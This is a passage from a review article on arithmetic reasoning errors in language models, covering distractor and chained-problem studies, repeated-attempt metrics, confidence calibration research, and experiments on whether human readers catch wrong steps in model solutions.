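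One of their transcripts contains a clear state-tracking error, even though the model had listed its quantities first. A conference begins with 29 engineers and 15 artists, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B correctly worked out that 11 of the 44 people had left. To find how many of those were artists, it should have subtracted the 2 engineers who left, but it subtracted the 27 who stayed, wrote 11 − 27 = 16, and ended up with −1 artists. The correct answer is 6. Because the result was impossible, the model's response did flag a problem, though it wrongly said the error was in the question. The sticker solution that halves Leo's old 6 produces no impossible number to reveal its mistake.

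### Extra clauses, relevant and irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some of their problems longer. In one, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 6 + 25 = $31. In a longer version, the price drops again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The longest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

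These clauses test state tracking fairly directly, because the price changes during the call. A solver that misses the second price change would answer $31, and one that misses the discount would answer $24, both of which are plausible phone bills.

Average accuracy fell with every added clause in all the models, and each clause lowered it more than the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that the models reason, because the losses accelerate while the number of steps grows steadily. But they note that a clause may add more than one step. In the phone problem, the second price change requires three more calculations, and the discount requires a comparison as well as a percentage. The results therefore show that longer problems are harder, but not how quickly the difficulty grows per step.

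Another test added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help.

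Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on whether the clauses are really irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 questions with clauses meant to be irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these questions because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose added clauses it judged a reasonable reader would ignore. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

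Much of the original drop may therefore come from models trying to make sense of a confusing question. However, the filtered set is too small to rule out a real drop of a few points, and the filter may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. None of the three models was a small open model of the kind that did worst in 2024. The kiwi problem also isn't very ambiguous, since small kiwis still count toward the total.

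### Feeding one answer into the next problem

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K problems in pairs. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that there are 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem, where Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches. His locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches. The prompt includes instructions to solve the first problem and use its answer as X in the second.

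The test has 1,200 pairs. The researchers also measured each model's accuracy on the first problems alone (S₁) and on the second problems alone with the value of X filled in (S₂). If joining the problems adds no difficulty, accuracy on the pairs should be S₁ × S₂, which is the compounding formula with two links. A model that solves 90% of each kind should then solve 81% of the pairs. Comparing a model's actual accuracy with this baseline separates the difficulty of connecting the problems from the difficulty of solving two problems instead of one.

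Most models fell short of this baseline, and the smaller or cheaper member of each family fell further short.

| Larger model | Points below S₁ × S₂ | Smaller or cheaper model | Points below S₁ × S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.0 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.9 |

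GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored above 90% on ordinary GSM8K, so the weakness was hard to see from those scores. Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved more than 80% of a set of competition problems but less than 60% of these pairs of school problems.

Hosseini and colleagues considered several explanations. Memorising test problems can't explain much, since most models solved the altered second problems about as well as the original ones. Some models were distracted, solving the first problem less often when the second followed it and tending to overlook details such as "each" or "per month".

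Four Llama and Gemma models solved the second problem almost as well as usual when an unrelated problem came before it. They did worse when it depended on the first answer, even when they had just worked out that answer correctly. The extra text alone did little harm, so the difficulty was in using the earlier result. The sticker problem has a similar step, which requires Leo's 14. However, the researchers didn't count how often a model used the wrong value for X, and they describe the errors only as subtle mistakes and overlooked details.

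Writing code instead of prose helped most models, especially the smaller ones. Accuracy on the pairs rose by 69% in relative terms for Llama 3 8B but only 2% for Llama 3 70B. In the code format, the second program starts with a line that sets X to the result of the first, so the model doesn't have to look the number up again. That would help with binding, but the computer also does the arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

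Training on GSM8K-style problems may hide the weakness. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised Gemma 2 9B's score by 22.8 points on GSM8K and by 4.8 points on the pairs. When the team trained Gemma 2 27B directly on GSM8K solutions, both scores rose at first. With further training, the GSM8K score kept rising while the score on the pairs fell.

All of these models date from 2024, and the link with size may be weaker now, as it was when Panda and colleagues tested models on procedures in 2026. But those procedures have no story, so the results don't show whether newer small models can carry an answer from one word problem to the next.

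### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Two measures describe how a model does over several attempts at the same question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. Both equal the model's accuracy when k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Researchers usually estimate them from a slightly larger number of attempts. Suppose a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

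pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With 5 right answers in 6 attempts, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the single wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
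| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48% instead of 33%. The formula gives a lower figure because it is based on drawing four of the six attempts without repeats. Over many sets of six attempts, its average equals the fourth power of the model's true chance of success, so it is the fairer estimate.

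Someone who can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a test on code, may care most about pass@k. Someone who asks for a total and uses the answer without checking it depends on pass@1, and a business that sends the same kind of question thousands of times needs a high pass^k.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to questions that most people find easy. Google published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at every question, without tools.

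Their main measure combines rewording with repetition: the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 right answers in a row. Even a model with 99% accuracy on every attempt would do this only 85% of the time. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and passed this stricter test on an average of 85.8% of families.

Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is unrelated to word problems. On the 57 text-only families, the nine best models passed the strict test 83% to 97% of the time. The category closest to word problems is "Math & Algorithmic", which has 40 families, but most of these involve following rules, sorting or editing strings of letters. Only three test plain arithmetic, and five test other quantitative reasoning. The table shows the share of the 40 families each model passed, first with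 the most reasoning its settings allowed and then with little.

| Model | Highest reasoning effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 13.2% |

The fast-tier models, in the last four rows, did worst at both settings, but low effort also made two of the strongest models unreliable. Six families involve following an object through a series of moves, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing state tracking. On these, more reasoning raised the pass rate by an average of 18.7 points across all 18 models. All of these figures are rough because there are so few families. Claude Haiku 5.5's 70.3%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

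Kelly and colleagues also had the language model Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong response for each question that a model had failed and name the cause. It attributed 132 of the errors to slips in carrying out a simple text procedure. Fast-tier models made 111 of these slips (54 by three Gemini models, 48 by GPT-6 Luna and 9 by Claude Haiku 5.5).

In 42 of the 132 cases, the response reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer. In the sticker problem, for example, a response could reach 33 for Maya and then answer 26. Every step in such a solution can be correct, so a checker that examines only the steps would pass it. A reader can catch the error by comparing the last step with the answer, but not by reading the answer alone.

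These counts don't show how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. That selection may also exaggerate the difference between fast-tier and stronger models. The first panel of five models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and some text questions may have qualified only because that model missed them. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, which makes the comparison fairer, although new models can inherit weaknesses from older ones. The labels are also approximate, since the researchers only spot-checked them by hand.

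People working without calculators answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve.

### When attempts disagree, and when they agree on a wrong answer

A user who doesn't know the right answer can still detect some errors by asking the question twice. If the question has only one right answer and the model answers 33 once and 29 the next time, at least one of those answers is wrong. This check requires a second attempt, whereas a confidence estimate based on token probabilities needs only a single answer. It also requires some randomness in how the software picks tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues always took the most probable token, and with that setting a second attempt would repeat the first.

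How strongly agreement between attempts indicates a correct answer depends on how a model's errors are distributed. For example, two models could both be right 80% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of error on each attempt at any problem, and when two attempts are both wrong, they match half the time. Two attempts then agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and on a wrong one in 2%, so an answer given twice is wrong only about 3% of the time. The second model always solves 80% of the problems and always makes the same mistake on each of the rest. Its attempts never disagree, so an answer given twice is still wrong 20% of the time.

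Real models fall between the two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts. The rest came from questions with mixed results, where repeating the question would have exposed the problem.

The published scores also put an upper limit, for each model, on the share of wrong attempts that fell on questions the model always missed. This limit is the shortfall in pass@4 divided by the shortfall in pass@1, because a question that a model misses six times out of six counts fully against its pass@4, while one that it sometimes gets right counts little or not at all.

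| Model | Wrong or missing answers, single attempts | Share of these on questions missed all six times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | At most 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | At most 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | At most 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | At most 52% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the true share is at least 85% because the model hardly ever gave mixed results, so repeating the questions would have revealed few of its errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made at least 48% of its errors on questions that it sometimes got right, so repetition is more useful for the less accurate models. These figures include questions with images, and the shares may differ for text alone.

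They also give only an upper limit on how often attempts agree on the same wrong answer, because six wrong attempts can give six different answers. Kelly and colleagues did not report how often the wrong answers matched, but two findings give reason to expect matches. In 40% of the failures they examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which leaves few possible wrong answers. In the kiwi problem, two models from different companies made the same subtraction and answered 185.

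State-tracking errors may be especially likely to produce the same wrong answer across attempts. An arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, but a model that overlooks Maya's gift will find the same 6 in the text each time, halve it and answer 29. If so, comparing attempts would catch arithmetic slips better than it catches outdated quantities. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

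Rewording a question may catch some errors that repeating it misses. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and solved the other three on every attempt. Many of those variants changed the content as well as the wording, so their answers often differed. For a word problem, a user could change the names and the order of the sentences but keep the numbers, then check whether the answer stays the same. For example, a model might update Leo's count more easily if the sticker problem began with his 6 stickers, before Maya's gift.

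## Measurements of confidence: how sure models are when they are wrong

Measuring confidence is often cheaper than repeating or rewording a question, but it helps only if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to the tokens it writes, the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is, or the tone of its prose. These can disagree. For example, a model could give the token "29" a probability of 60%, say it is 95% sure when asked, and write "Maya therefore has 29 stickers" without any sign of doubt. The studies below measure token probabilities, which companies that sell access to models often withhold, and stated confidence. They don't measure tone, since it matters mostly through its effect on readers.

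### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups that each span 10 percentage points. They then compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

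ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 60 | 97% | 48 (80%) | 17 points |
| 80–90% | 25 | 85% | 20 (80%) | 5 points |
| 50–60% | 15 | 55% | 9 (60%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.60 × 17 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 12.2 percentage points, usually written as 0.122. Over all 100 answers, average confidence is 87.7% and accuracy is 77%, a gap of 10.7 points. The ECE is larger because the model was underconfident in the last group, which reduces the overall gap but adds to the ECE.

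A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 77% of the time and assigns 77% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence is the same for 29 as for 33. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing again scores 0.5.

### Why a wrong answer gets a high probability

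The model predicts its final answer from the problem and the working it has already written. Suppose that when the model reaches Leo's gift in the sticker problem, it puts 60% of the probability on halving his earlier count of 6 and 40% on first working out that he now has 14. If the software draws the first option, 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and 26 + 3 = 29 are easy to predict, and "29" might get a probability of 99% as the next word after "Maya therefore has". If the software had drawn the second option, "33" would have got about 99% too.

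The probability of 29 before the model writes anything is quite different. It is an average over all the workings the model might write:

P(answer | problem) = Σ P(working | problem) × P(answer | problem, working).

In the example this comes to about 0.6 × 0.99, or 59%. The probability of the answer tokens leaves out the 0.6, so it measures how well the answer fits the working but is weak evidence that the working is right. The same applies to arithmetic slips, because once the model has written 26 + 7 = 34, it will probably repeat 34 in the last line.

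Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They tested it on models that answer questions about images, comparing how well several measures of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

| Version | Accuracy | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement among ten attempts |
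|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Chain of thought | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning model | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

As accuracy rose, the answer-token probability became less useful, and it was almost useless for the reasoning model. Agreement between attempts became more useful, because each attempt is made without seeing the working from the others.

To test the cause, the researchers took 3,900 chains of thought that mentioned the final answer, from a different set of picture questions, which require general knowledge. They covered every mention of the answer and recalculated the probability of that same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without written steps. Covering the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, where covering random words made the ranking worse,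 perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation.

Text-only models show a similar pattern. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that a chain of thought reduced errors but obscured the signals that detection methods use to find them. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that the probability of the final-answer tokens is a poor guide to whether the response is right.

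### Five small models on school problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements for word problems. It tests five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, on GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into GSM8K problems, and on SVAMP, a set of simpler problems. The table gives the ECE of the average answer-token probability.

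| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | GSM-Hard: accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5% | 0.218 | 99.3% | 25.8% | 0.725 | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 0.166 | 99.0% | 35.0% | 0.622 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 65.0% | 0.304 | 95.4% | 32.0% | 0.637 | 95.7% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 93.8% | 0.062 | 100% | 70.1% | 0.298 | 99.9% |
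| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 95.8% | 0.042 | 100% | 81.0% | 0.190 | 100% |

The implied confidence is the accuracy plus the ECE. It equals the model's average confidence if the model was overconfident in every group. If the model was underconfident in some groups, as in the invented example, its average confidence was lower. The Qwen models were almost certainly overconfident in every group, because each model's largest gap in any group is practically the same as its average gap. Nearly all their answers must have fallen into the top group. For the other three models, overconfidence in every group is a plausible assumption, since the best single correction for each model lowered its probabilities.

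Llama 3.2 3B was about as confident when it solved a quarter of the problems as when it solved three quarters. Qwen3 8B Thinking is close to 100% confident whether it is right or wrong, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K is excellent only because it makes few errors.

GSM-Hard uses larger numbers but leaves the story unchanged, so most of the extra errors on it are probably arithmetic slips. Ma and colleagues did not report confidence separately for slips and state-tracking errors. DeepSeek's accuracy was low partly because the prompt required an answer format different from the one the model learned in training.

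### Averaging, verification and recalibration

If the answer tokens come too late to reflect the model's uncertainty, earlier tokens in the working may still reflect it. In the sticker example, the low probability was at the step where the model picked Leo's 6. Ma and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution. They also tried several methods that require extra computation. The table gives the ECE for two of the five models.

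| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM-Hard | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | Qwen3 4B, GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens only | 0.218 | 0.725 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| All tokens, ordinary average | 0.124 | 0.636 | 0.035 | 0.266 |
| All tokens, geometric average | 0.092 | 0.597 | 0.028 | 0.256 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.055 | 0.251 | 0.062 | 0.285 |
| Random disturbance of the network | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.188 |
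| Answer tokens after recalibration | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.077 |

The ordinary average over all tokens lowered the ECE for every model on every problem set. As a solution gets longer, its running average tends to rise when the final answer is right and fall when it is wrong. The differences are small because one low-probability token barely changes an average over many high-probability ones. If 79 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 5%, the ordinary average is 97.8%. The geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the 80th root, is 95.4%. A single unlikely token lowers the geometric average more, which may be why it did better on GSM-Hard.

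Neither average can help detect an error if the model gave the mistaken step a high probability. A model that overlooks Maya's gift might give the 6 a probability of 97%, and then no token in the working has a low probability.

Part of the lower ECE may also be coincidental. The average over the whole working is lower than the answer's probability for nearly every solution, right or wrong, which happens to bring it closer to the model's accuracy. The Brier score helps separate this effect from any real ability to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a constant confidence of 100% would score 0.176, and a constant 82.4%, the model's true accuracy, would score 0.145. The answer tokens' probability scored 0.167, and the ordinary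 average over the whole working scored 0.131. The working therefore helps distinguish right from wrong solutions, but only modestly.

To verify an answer, the researchers asked the model whether it was true or false and compared the probabilities of those two words:

confidence = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)).

This brought large improvements for the two Llama models and almost none for Qwen3 4B. DeepSeek's ECE on GSM8K rose slightly, from 0.304 to 0.315. Another version adds the question directly after the solution, so the model doesn't have to process everything again. It cut the number of tokens to process by 88% and did at least as well in 10 of 15 cases. In the other five it was sometimes much worse. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM-Hard, for example, the ECE was 0.481 instead of 0.251.

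Monte Carlo dropout, the network disturbance, switches off random parts of the model several times and measures how much its predictions for the answer tokens change. It had the lowest ECE of the uncalibrated measures on GSM-Hard for all five models, but it needs about five extra passes. The researchers also used 100 labelled examples for each model and problem set to choose the strength of the disturbance, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the level of confidence to the data.

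Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its measured accuracy. Researchers mark a set of answers as right or wrong, then use isotonic regression to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. A confidence of 99% might then become 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B, 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement on all three problem sets. GSM-Hard needed the fewest examples, because a small random sample of an easier set may contain hardly any errors.

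Such a correction can fail badly on another model or problem set. Llama 3.1 8B's answer-token ECE on GSM8K was 0.166. A correction learned from the same model on GSM-Hard raised it to 0.355, and one learned from Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised it to 0.624. With Platt scaling, a simpler method that applies one adjustment to all scores, the correction from Qwen gave an ECE of 0.824. That equals Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero for answers that were right 82% of the time. This probably happened because Qwen's probabilities are so close to 100% that the correction maps slightly lower ones to almost zero. Transfer from easy to hard problems was safer. A Platt correction learned from Llama on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSM-Hard from 0.622 to 0.539, but most of the overconfidence remained.

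Recalibration also has a limit that more data can't remove. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that a strictly monotone correction, one that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, doesn't change the trade-off between how many questions a system answers and how many it gets wrong. If the wrong 29 and the right 33 both start at 99%, they both end at 80%, which is better calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check.

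How well ranking answers by confidence separates right ones from wrong ones depends on the model. After recalibration, Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens had a Brier score of 0.134 on GSM8K, so small differences between probabilities near 100% carried some information. Qwen3 4B scored 0.059, while a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would score 0.058, so its answer-token probability did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

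### The model's own answers

How confident a model is that an answer is true depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then measured the model's confidence in it. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

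On GSM8K, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 19.5 percentage points with the true-or-false method, 10.1 points when models stated a percentage, and 13.5 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The true-or-false difference ranged from 2 points for Gemma 3 27B to 37 for Llama 3.1 70B, so larger models did not reliably show less bias. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on general-knowledge questions, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

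Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. On GSM8K, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the true-or-false method by 14 points on average. But on general-knowledge questions, confidence shifted by broadly similar amounts for right and wrong answers, so presenting the answer this way may do more to correct the overall level of confidence than to help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

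The bias could explain why the less compute-intensive verification method, which leaves the solution in the model's own reply, did so much worse for Llama 3.2 3B on GSM-Hard. It can't be the full explanation, since that method did as well or better in most other cases.

Training as a chat assistant seems to cause much of the overconfidence. In the same study, the ECE on general-knowledge questions was 13 points higher on average for models with this training than for their base models, and the chat format added almost 3 points. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A base model learns only to predict text. If it were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, it could improve its predictions by lowering that confidence, so training pushes it towards calibration. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't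 have this effect.

### Asking small models how sure they are

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires no access to token probabilities, but small models tend to give nearly the same percentage every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95% or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROC of the ratings was between 0.53 and 0.68. These results come from one short prompt, and other ways of asking might get more varied ratings.

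The gap is even larger on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered 16% to 29% of a set of ten-choice questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, while their token probabilities were closer to it. According to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the part of the network that inflates stated confidence responds to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

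Commercial models vary much more. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of which required several steps of precise calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall Brier score of 0.103. The fast-tier Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations, but Flash-Lite was neither. Within each family and generation, the larger model had the better score. GPT-5 also did better with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141).

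Studies disagree on whether more reasoning improves calibration, mainly because they look at different sets of answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated over all their answers and that the advantage grew with model size, although they rarely stated confidence below 55%. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning. These findings are compatible because a model may become better calibrated overall by solving more problems, even as it becomes more confident in its remaining errors.

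### Signals that the usual measures miss

A model may have information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals from Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.70, and the best probe of its activations reached 0.84. The study also reports 0.999 for ten repeated attempts, but that signal is a count of correct attempts, which users can't compute without the answer key.

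Cacioli then trained the model to give a confidence that matched how often it had been right in ten attempts. The planned version of the experiment failed because it left out most questions the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained hardly any examples of low confidence. A second version included those questions and raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.77. The model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time, and it was right on 22% of the questions where it gave 5% and 77% of those where it gave 95%. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This second version was not part of the original plan, so it needs to be repeated.

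Studies of reasoning tasks have found similar results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, report that probes could judge with high accuracy whether intermediate answers were correct. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), models that wrote longer chains of thought on science questions were less accurate and stated lower confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which of 87 open mathematical problems it would resolve. It was far too optimistic, but it tended to give higher ratings to the problems it did resolve.

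Repeated attempts provide the clearest counter-evidence on school problems. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, this confidence was too low. If 30 of 50 attempts at the sticker problem give the answer 33, the model's confidence is 60%, but answers with that much support were almost always right.

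Ma and colleagues found extreme overconfidence on the same problem set because they measured the answer-token probability, which takes one working as given. The share of attempts averages over many workings, as in the formula above, so it includes the uncertainty about whether to use Leo's 6 or his 14. On harder, mostly competition-level problems, chat-trained models were overconfident when measured by the share of attempts too, which means their attempts often gave the same wrong answer.

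## Experiments with readers: who notices a wrong step

Most people who use a chatbot see only its text, not its token probabilities, and a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one. Several experiments show that people often miss errors in fluent explanations, but only a few used arithmetic. None of the experiments described here measured whether readers miss an outdated quantity more often than a wrong sum.

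### Errors planted in moral explanations

The clearest comparison of error types comes from a study of explanations about social behaviour rather than arithmetic. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers an image and a short text about a social situation, along with one explanation that ended by judging the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original explanations, and the researchers checked them for flaws. They left some intact and edited others to omit a necessary step, contradict an earlier statement, or invent a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely".

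Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system. The last column of the table shows the share of participants who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Average trust | Missed the error, high agreement or trust |
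|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Some readers who reported an error when a step was omitted probably hadn't noticed the omission, since 15.5% reported errors even in flawless explanations. If readers who missed the planted error reported one at that same rate, only about 28% noticed the omissions, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for inventions.

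Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures evidently include explanations without errors, because the reporting rate for the three kinds of flawed explanations averages about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. The effect was largest for omissions. Tone made no clear difference to agreement or trust.

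People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who saw a flawless explanation (3.12 and 3.23), while people who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). Finding the error may have lowered their trust, but they may instead have read more critically because they already disagreed with the verdict.

All of this material consisted of moral judgements about images, so applying the results to arithmetic is an inference. One reason for doubt is that Park and colleagues chose moral judgements as a worst case. Such judgements have no answer key and readers bring their own opinions to them, whereas the sticker problem has one right answer and few people care whether Maya ends up with 29 stickers or 33. Park and colleagues also concede that some omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. A reader could reasonably let those pass, but leaving out the 8 stickers Leo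 received changes the answer.

But the sticker solution does resemble an omission. It leaves out the line 6 + 8 = 14, so there is no false sum for a reader to find. The line that halves 6 contradicts the story, but a reader will notice this only if they remember Maya's gift at that point. A reader could solve the whole problem independently and compare answers, but people often use a chatbot to avoid that work.

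### Students checking school problems

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to each check ten solutions to multi-step word problems from GSM8K, with no time limit. One solution was correct. The other nine each contained a planted error, one for each type in the classification by Li, Wang and colleagues, including a wrong number from the question, a missing step and a miscalculation. Students who judged a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step.

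Some students read ordinary text and others used one of three interactive formats.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Colour-coded text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like lines with a list of variables | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

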